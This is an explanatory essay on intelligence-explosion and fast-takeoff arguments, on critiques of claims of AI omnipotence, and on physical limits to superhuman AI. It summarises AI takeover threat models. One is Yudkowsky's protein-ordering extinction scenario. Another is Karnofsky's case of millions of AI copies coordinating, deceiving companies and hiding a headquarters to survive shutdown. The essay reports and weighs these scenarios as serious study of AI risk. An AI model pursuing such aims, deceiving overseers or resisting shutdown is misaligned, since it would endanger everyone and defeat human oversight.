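# Fast AI takeoff, claims of AI omnipotence, and how quickly capabilities can grow

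## What do "foom", "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Recursive self-improvement would drive a takeoff. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Foom is the informal name for the most extreme case, in which a single system improves itself far beyond human ability in days or less.

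For decades the subject was discussed mostly on internet forums, in popular books and by a few philosophers. By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, as Booth reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). The old terms are now common, and people often use them interchangeably.

### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.

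1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any human can.
2. Humans built the first such machine, so it is at most the best that humans can design. A better designer than humans can therefore build something better than that machine.
3. The new machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.

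Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make".

The steps in Good's argument establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. An explosion also requires better designers to keep finding large enough improvements fast enough. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the assumption about size explicit. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

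Chalmers also showed how the thesis could fail. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, but its own successor gains only 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet even an endless series never gets more than about 21% above the first designer's intelligence. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

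A claim about how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen requires a separate premise. Chalmers assumed that the machines run on much faster hardware than brains do. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the designers get faster but not smarter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the speed argument in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the speedup well short of infinity, as Chalmers noted, but perhaps only after it had far exceeded the speed of a human brain.

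For the sake of the argument, Chalmers assumed only that AI would go from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman "within decades", though he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess. A person can accept everything Good concluded without expecting foom.

### From self-improvement to foom

Yudkowsky extended Good's argument to claim that an intelligence explosion could take only days. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), he popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" and may well have coined it. He observed that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in more of the same, but could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI, however, could rewrite the intelligence that does its inventing. Yudkowsky thought this process was unlikely to result in human-scale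 progress. According to a summary of his December 2008 post on the subject, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, if you turn a capable process on itself, you should "either see it flatline, or FOOM".

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later restated the question in terms of returns, asking how much an AI gets back if it invests its thinking in improving its own thinking. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms.

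When k is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was slow enough to control, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the return on it. Yudkowsky's foom needs both a high return and a short cycle. The AI would improve by rewriting its software or taking over more existing computers, without waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

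### One system or many

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects them. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

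Hanson then offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Few groups have ever been so far ahead in such a general technology. But Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at making tools. Hanson argued that this was because a tool needs a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

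Human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Yudkowsky attributed this to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work, and to the way early wins help secure later ones. I think Engelbart's case favors neither side by much. It is good evidence that helpful tools don't cause runaway growth while the people using them stay the same, but Engelbart had no tool that could do the research.

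 Hanson's point about thousands of small insights survives, since an AI researcher would need them too.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about foom but agreed on a good deal else. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as unequal resources or a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close together, such as information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. Hanson also expected rapid economic growth. Yudkowsky's 2013 report cites Hanson's forecast that, once machines can do human work, the world economy would double within a month to a year.

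Hanson specifically doubted a *local* explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of one, in which a small team with a single AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in software architecture, and quickly gets ahead of everyone else. This would require the team's improvements to help the team far more than they help others. The large companies now competing in AI look little like that small team, but one of them might still pull away from the others.

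### How fast is "fast"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long they last in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People would have time to create new laws and institutions during a takeoff that lasted decades, but one that lasted hours would be over before most people heard of it.

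Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Much of his case depends on "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than the work of others. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, reconstructs the argument in ten steps and finds it weak around crossover, because it requires either that crossover be close or that growth be explosive before the system gets there.

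"Fast or moderate" covers everything from minutes to years. Bostrom's own worked model sits toward the slow end of that range and is a moderate takeoff by his labels. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The model's growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until the curve goes vertical at a fixed date. Thorstad objects that such growth has to last through many doublings, and rapid growth often doesn't. A well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

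These terms were never used very precisely, and usage has loosened further since Bostrom wrote. In the 2008 comments under Yudkowsky's post *What I Think, If Not Why*, readers were already discussing a "foom that took two years". Recent writers also call a takeoff fast if it takes up to about a year, which Bostrom would have called moderate. The meaning of "slow" has shifted too, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted a "slow takeoff" that builds up gradually and still ends in hyperbolic growth. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may therefore expect it to take about as long, so it helps to ask them for a number of months.

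### Where AI progress comes from

Any such number depends on what makes AI better. Developers produce a modern AI model by training it. During training, a program adjusts itself, over an enormous number of calculations, until it does well on many examples. Four ingredients matter most.

- **Training compute** is the computing power that goes into those calculations. More of it, used well, gives a more capable model.
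- **Algorithms** are the methods for turning compute into ability. Researchers measure progress here as algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a given level of ability requires. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain since 2019 at a factor of 700 for matching GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of that year. That works out at roughly 2.5 times a year.
- **Data** are the examples, and a shortage of good ones can hold a model back however much compute it gets.
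- **Experiments** are how researchers find better algorithms. They train many trial models that the public never sees. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments.

People have supplied the ideas for those experiments, and AI now supplies some of them too, along with much of the code. This creates the loop that matters for foom, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In a slower loop, more capable AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

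AI can speed up the first loop by thinking better or by running in more copies. Neither supplies more chips or cuts a month-long training run to a day. How far AI research can progress without more hardware is one of the main points on which takeoff forecasts differ.

### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

Good treated a machine that can design machines as enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues separate four conditions that lie along the way:

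- **Feedback:** AI helps to improve AI. Most technologies feed back on themselves a little.
- **Full automation of research:** AI can do all the research that people do, at least as well and as cheaply.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or hardware.
- **Intelligence explosion:** capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most writers mean something milder, in which years of progress fit into months.

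A feedback loop can exist but have a tiny effect. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

A made-up laboratory shows how some of the other conditions can be met without the rest. Its staff and hardware stay fixed. Its first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling takes twice as much research work as the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. How long each further doubling takes then depends on how much faster the laboratory works after the previous one.

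| Case | Research speed after each doubling | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback: people do most of the research | × 1.1 | 12, 22, 40, 72 |
| Full automation: AI does all of it | × 1.5 | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| Acceleration that meets a bottleneck | × 2.5 three times, then × 1.5 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 8.2, 10.9 |
| Explosion | × 2.5 every time | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9, 3.9 |

In the second row, no human does any research, and progress still slows down because the work gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it. In the third row, progress accelerates for a while, but not enough to count as an explosion. Six doublings take four and a half years instead of the six years they would have taken at the original pace. The last row is the only one in which an infinite series of doublings fits into a fixed span, here five years. Most of those doublings come near the end of the span, and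 the five after the tenth take a little over four months.

A bottleneck like the one in the third row is likely. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall when the parts it improves less become the limit. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If low-level code already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double its efficiency. As of September 2026, the group's rough estimate was that the feedback loops were too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but were getting stronger.

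### Speed, height and reach

The table concerns speed, or how fast AI improves. People often combine claims about speed with claims about height (how far AI improves before it levels off) and reach (what the resulting AI can do in the world).

A takeoff's speed, its height (how capable the AI becomes) and its reach (how much the AI can do in the world) can vary independently. Chalmers's series of diminishing gains, run on very fast computers, might finish in a week but stop 21% above its starting point. Another AI might take fifty years to reach vastly superhuman ability. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that a machine might be extremely intelligent and have no power, if power means the capacity to act in the real world.

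Yudkowsky's 2013 illustration of foom includes all three claims. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware (speed). It becomes smart enough to work out how proteins fold (height). Then it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular factories (reach). Facts about software can't show how well a molecular factory would work on the first attempt, but a reader who finds the first step plausible can easily accept the last one too. Bostrom's idea that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, is also a claim about reach.

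Chalmers distinguished abilities that can be used to improve themselves, such as programming, from other abilities. On his account, an intelligence explosion rapidly increases the first kind, and the others rise only to the extent that they correlate with it. He found such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model as "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve at an ordinary pace.

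## Does the fast-takeoff argument really claim that AI could do anything?

No well-known advocate of the fast-takeoff argument has claimed that an AI could do literally anything, and Yudkowsky, who makes some of the boldest claims, accepts that physical limits exist. Advocates claim that these limits are so far above human abilities that they would not protect anyone. Critics have often treated this as a belief in omnipotence, and some of the advocates' language makes that reading easy.

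### What the advocates wrote

One of the boldest claims comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 post *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Half of the post is a short story in which humans with an average IQ of 140 receive pictures from another universe, ten years apart, encoded in flickering stars. In the story, the world's best minds study each picture and have the foreign physics roughly right by the third. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently.

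At the end of the story, the humans trick the slow-witted aliens they correspond with into building nanomachines for them. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. Much of the humans' power comes from this assumed difference in speed.

In the same post, Yudkowsky agrees that there is a maximum to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but adds that a supernova's power output is also "bounded", and that a flame-retardant suit won't help against one. About where the maximum lies in practice, he writes, "I don't trust my ability to set limits on the abilities of Bayesian superintelligences."

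Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post with a later edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. In the scenario, an AI orders proteins by email, as in his 2013 illustration of foom, and gets an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds artificial bacteria that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower bound" on what a sufficiently intelligent AI could do. More generally, he claims that such an AI, given a reasonable channel for influencing the world, "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

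That is a claim about a minimum, and it is extremely strong. It is also hard to test, because if an AI failed to build the factory, one could always reply that it wasn't "sufficiently" intelligent. The claim becomes informative only when someone says how much intelligence is enough and why an AI would reach that level.

Bostrom was more cautious. The abstract of *Superintelligence* describes a machine that "could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond our control", and compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. As Thorstad reconstructs the argument, a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The resulting AI could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

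How much power it takes to dominate the world depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and people still argue about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. If it could have, then it had a decisive strategic advantage even though it couldn't cure most cancers or reach the Moon.

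More recent claims also compare AI with people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would win but not how, much as a beginner playing a chess program can be confident of losing without foreseeing how. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, several chief executives have said they intend to build an AI that surpasses humanity "in every way".

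The closest thing to a claim of omnipotence comes from an optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thorstad quotes his 2005 claim that nanotechnology would make it possible to create "virtually any physical product" and would eventually make even death solvable.

### The charge of omnipotence

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made the accusation most directly in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called the belief a religion for people who don't believe in God, with an AI that is "omnipotent, omniscient" and either benevolent or the Devil. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) discusses the talk and summarizes the fear as being that an AI will "bootstrap itself into a god".

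Cegłowski's criticism has a basis in Bostrom's writing. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines nanofactories springing up on every square meter of the globe to produce nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles. He also quotes Bostrom's list of what an AI would have to master to take over: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. But people already do everything on that list. Cegłowski's own scenario, in which a robot spends a weekend improving its sense of humor until humanity dies laughing, is a caricature, as he told his audience. He wanted to "vaccinate" them against the argument.

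In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a boundless power that can solve any problem. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book published in Popular Science, groups the fear of a robot uprising with other predictions of catastrophe made by people who can't deny that life has been improving.

AI researcher François Chollet wrote in a 2017 essay that believers in an intelligence explosion regard intelligence as a superpower that confers "almost supernatural capabilities". Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He added that someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a law about pressure and temperature that nobody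 then knew. But he also wrote that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy.

So "omnipotent" misdescribes what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote. Yudkowsky is also right that having limits doesn't make an AI harmless. But unknown limits aren't necessarily very high, and his refusal to specify them can make it seem that critics have to prove where they are. Advocates still need to show why a fast takeoff would lead to control of the world.

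### From speed to power

The inference has four steps. Each needs something that the previous one doesn't supply.

1. An AI that can do AI research improves itself many times in a short period. Each improvement must help enough with the next, and no slow input, such as new chips or long experiments, can set the pace.
2. The AI becomes vastly more intelligent than any human. The ceiling must be far above human level, and the gains must carry over from programming to subjects such as biology and strategy.
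3. The AI invents and builds technology that people could not. Intelligence must have been the missing ingredient, rather than data, experiments, materials or factories.
4. The AI uses the technology to take control of the world. It must be stronger than all its opponents together, including other AIs, and they must fail to stop it in time. The AI, or somebody directing it, must also want control.

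Thorstad mostly attacks the growth assumptions in the first two steps. He argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, physical constraints limit hardware, and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

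He also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength.

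The Elo example is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Leaving draws aside, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo therefore means an exponential rise in those odds, which matter more than the rating for predicting who would win a conflict.

Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for the growth assumptions. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who could design a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries are plentiful, can't show that the returns will last. In his model, Bostrom assumes that improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter. He based this on the historical doubling of computer capacity, supposing that the research effort behind it had stayed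 roughly constant. By one estimate, that effort had to rise eighteenfold.

Thorstad concludes that advocates of a fast takeoff haven't justified much confidence in one, but he doesn't claim it is impossible, and none of this shows that it is. He also asks them to explain why an AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person should have "impressive and godlike powers". "Godlike" is stronger than anything in Bostrom's abstract, but the question is fair, because we can't tell what an AI could do just from multiplying a score by a thousand. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one scale. On that view, an AI could be brilliant at most things and still fail at something that looks obvious.

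In his essay, Chollet challenges nearly every step of the fast-takeoff argument. He argues that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, so improving the brain alone can't raise it indefinitely. As evidence, he points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, or even solve most of its major problems.

Yudkowsky's answer to the point about IQ is convincing. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets didn't show that humans couldn't. Human ability was evidently not the limit in Go, since in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play in three days, without studying human games, and far surpassed the best human players.

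But Go has fixed rules, and a program that knows them can play itself millions of times without interacting with the outside world. An AI can't practice biology or politics that way. Yudkowsky wrote that even if a mind needs some experience of a new problem, it doesn't necessarily need a lot. That's true, but the amount could still be large. He allows for substantial delays in his own guess about AI research. If researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, he wrote, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. Even so, a year's progress would take about a week.

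Chollet has since emphasized the ceiling more. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes posts from March 2026 in which he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, rather than a tower taller. Past some point, the ball is so nearly round that more work makes little difference. Machines would still be faster than people and remember more, but Chollet thinks people can get most of those benefits from their tools. Smith is open to the idea of a ceiling but doubts that tools and teamwork can close the gap with machines, because human collaborators have to put what they know into words, whereas an AI can work directly with patterns too complicated to explain.

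Cegłowski's best arguments concern the move from intelligence to power. He lists six premises for Bostrom's argument, ending with fast self-improvement, but doesn't include the premise that intelligence brings control over the physical world. In his account, the AI simply talks people into giving it factories and custom DNA. He replies that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s.

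Cegłowski's animal examples don't prove much. Most owners do get their cats to the vet when necessary, and the Emu War involved only a handful of soldiers with two machine guns. His desert island argument is better. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability to make chips belongs to a whole civilization. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

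Much of today's gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge and equipment, which weakens a comparison Yudkowsky relies on heavily. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but almost none of our technology. An AI would inherit the written part of our accumulated knowledge, but it would still need someone's laboratories and factories, at least at the beginning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the last step in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't run the world. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. A reader replied that thousands of copies of an AI could cooperate,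 and could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's. That is a reasonable answer about cooperation among the AIs, but it doesn't explain how they would acquire authority over people.

Pinker's main objection is about motives. In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom agree that intelligence and goals are separate. They infer that an AI could have almost any goal, and that control over resources would help with most of them. Pinker therefore disagrees with them about what an AI would do with power, but his objection doesn't address how powerful it could become.

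### Fast without great power, powerful without great speed

Even if Chollet is right about the ceiling, an AI might reach it within a week of matching humans. It might then be better than any person at mathematics and programming, and do a year's thinking in an hour. But it could not make a new drug without a laboratory, test it without patients, or manufacture it without a factory. Even the AI described in *AGI Ruin* relies at first on a commercial supplier for proteins and on a person to mix them in a beaker.

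Great power can also build up slowly. Patel points to Britain, where Richard Trevithick developed the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but the country produced many inventors like him and built a global empire over several generations. Patel expects AI to gain power in a similar way, as automated firms outcompete everyone else by ordinary means, without any single AI having to outthink the world.

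Smith also expects AI to have large effects even if it isn't vastly smarter than people. One reason is that AI can be copied as fast as people build data centers. Another is that it could help companies learn skills that nobody has managed to write down. His example is Zeiss, whose best mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. No individual at Zeiss knows how the company does this, because the knowledge is spread among many employees as small tricks. With enough sensors and cameras, an AI might learn these tricks by watching people work.

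Even a slower takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2019 post. If AI makes all research ten times faster and one rival stays a year behind another, the gap between them grows to what used to be ten years of progress. The laggard might not stay a year behind, because it could copy or steal the leader's work, and faster research would also help it catch up. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself expects that two years after one group can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

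Speed still matters to the argument because, as Thorstad notes and Bostrom acknowledged, a slower takeoff gives other projects time to compete and people time to react. Anyone who stops assuming a fast takeoff needs another reason to expect that one AI, or one group of AIs, would end up in charge.

### How large an advantage is enough?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people, if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

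His numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations, and that running it takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, and might soon number in the billions.

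This reply avoids most of the objections to vast intelligence. It doesn't depend on AI far surpassing human intelligence or deducing physics from watching apples fall. It doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement either, because the population of AIs appears as soon as training ends and the owner switches to running copies. If Karnofsky is right, showing that AI can't be omnipotent does little to show that it is safe.

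Karnofsky still has to show that the AIs would act together against people. He assumes that they do, "for some weird reason", in order to ask what would happen next. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, but AIs from competing companies might have different aims or report one another. He says that a balance of power among companies wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other rather than with us, which is true but depends on the same assumption.

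The AIs would also have to survive attempts to switch them off. Karnofsky thinks a large population of them would probably find a way. They might recruit human allies to rent servers, or deceive a company about what its computers were doing, to create a safe "headquarters" from which to build military strength. He describes these scenarios as speculative. A headquarters would need electricity and replacement parts from outside until it became self-sufficient, and the longer that took, the more chances people would have to find it.

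Thorstad also objects that anyone whose argument relies on ordinary abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and access to weapons, has to explain how they add up to a catastrophe. He notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of destroying humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Karnofsky has somewhat less to prove, because he counts the forcible containment of humanity as defeat.

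The size of the advantage also depends on what other AIs exist when the 300 million copies arrive. If AI has improved gradually, other companies and governments will already be running large numbers of slightly weaker AIs, some of them to guard computer systems and look for intruders. The new AIs would have to overcome those defenders too, or persuade them to change sides.

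## What would limit a superhuman AI in the physical world?

A superhuman AI would still face missing information, calculations too large for any computer, slow experiments, a shortage of factories, and people who won't cooperate. Most of these would delay it rather than stop it, and for how long would depend heavily on the task.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He borrows from economics and calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low, meaning that hiring more of them doesn't help much. Similarly, being smarter helps enormously with a mathematical proof but does very little for someone waiting for a broken leg to heal.

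Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei expects their effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. He lists five limits on them: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

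### A project held up by waiting

A hypothetical ten-year research project shows how much the slow parts of a task matter. The researchers spend three years thinking and seven waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits.

| Change | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1 day | 7 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
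| Waiting halved | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 day | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, waiting cut to a seventh | 1 day | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

Suppose a project takes ten years, three spent thinking and seven spent waiting. Thinking a thousand times faster would make the project only 1.4 times as fast, and instantaneous thought would barely improve on that. Halving the waiting, without any AI, would help slightly more. To finish the project in one year, the AI would have to eliminate six of the seven years of waiting.

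The split between thinking time and waiting time varies widely between projects. The table also treats waiting time as independent of the quality of thinking, although a smarter researcher might need fewer experiments. Much of the disagreement about AI's power in the physical world is about how many experiments a smarter researcher could avoid.

### Too little information

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple in *That Alien Message* implies that a superintelligence would need very few observations. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a 3,000-word reply to that passage.

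The reply grants that the first few frames would teach an AI a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its center move further across the picture than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the AI can notice that the apple is speeding up. After that the frames get repetitive, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

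The video doesn't show that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side speed up together and don't visibly move toward each other. Gravity does pull them together, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in the 18th century with a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance, and an enclosure to keep out drafts, and titotal points out that nobody does that kind of experiment by accident.

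The AI could explain the fall with Newton's law only by supposing that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. Simpler explanations fit the video just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. The theory explains a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and it correctly predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

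The apple and the grass in the post's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity, so an AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would have general relativity under consideration, but titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Yudkowsky's weaker claim may well be true. The accelerating spaceship supports it, since Einstein got to general relativity partly by noticing that a person in a closed, accelerating box would feel the same thing they feel under gravity. But a theory that is one of thousands under consideration isn't much use for building anything.

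The best reply is that a real AI wouldn't start from three frames. It could look up general relativity, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than the AI in the thought experiment. It would lack information only where people haven't collected it. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do no better, unless they could get a bigger accelerator built sooner. An AI could also lack data about a particular object, such as a lump of silicon. The silicon's band gap, which determines how it conducts electricity, depends partly on its impurities, and no one can deduce those from the laws of physics.

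People also fail to use much of the information they have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but Amodei notes that people took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes in general. An AI that had read every biology paper might have made the connection much earlier.

### Calculations that grow out of reach

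An AI that knows the laws of physics might still be unable to work out what they imply. Physicists have had the equation for the behavior of electrons for about a century. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each of the 28 electrons in a tiny piece of salt has 1,000 possible positions. The electrons all affect one another, so a computer solving the equation has to store a number for every combination of positions. That is 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer a thousand times larger could handle exactly one more electron.

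Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common, rough method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate method, GW, it grows with the fourth power. If the rough method takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the rough method takes about two years and GW takes about 19,000 years. Even GW has given a band gap for diamond, a very simple material, that was off by about 8%.

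Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by 40.

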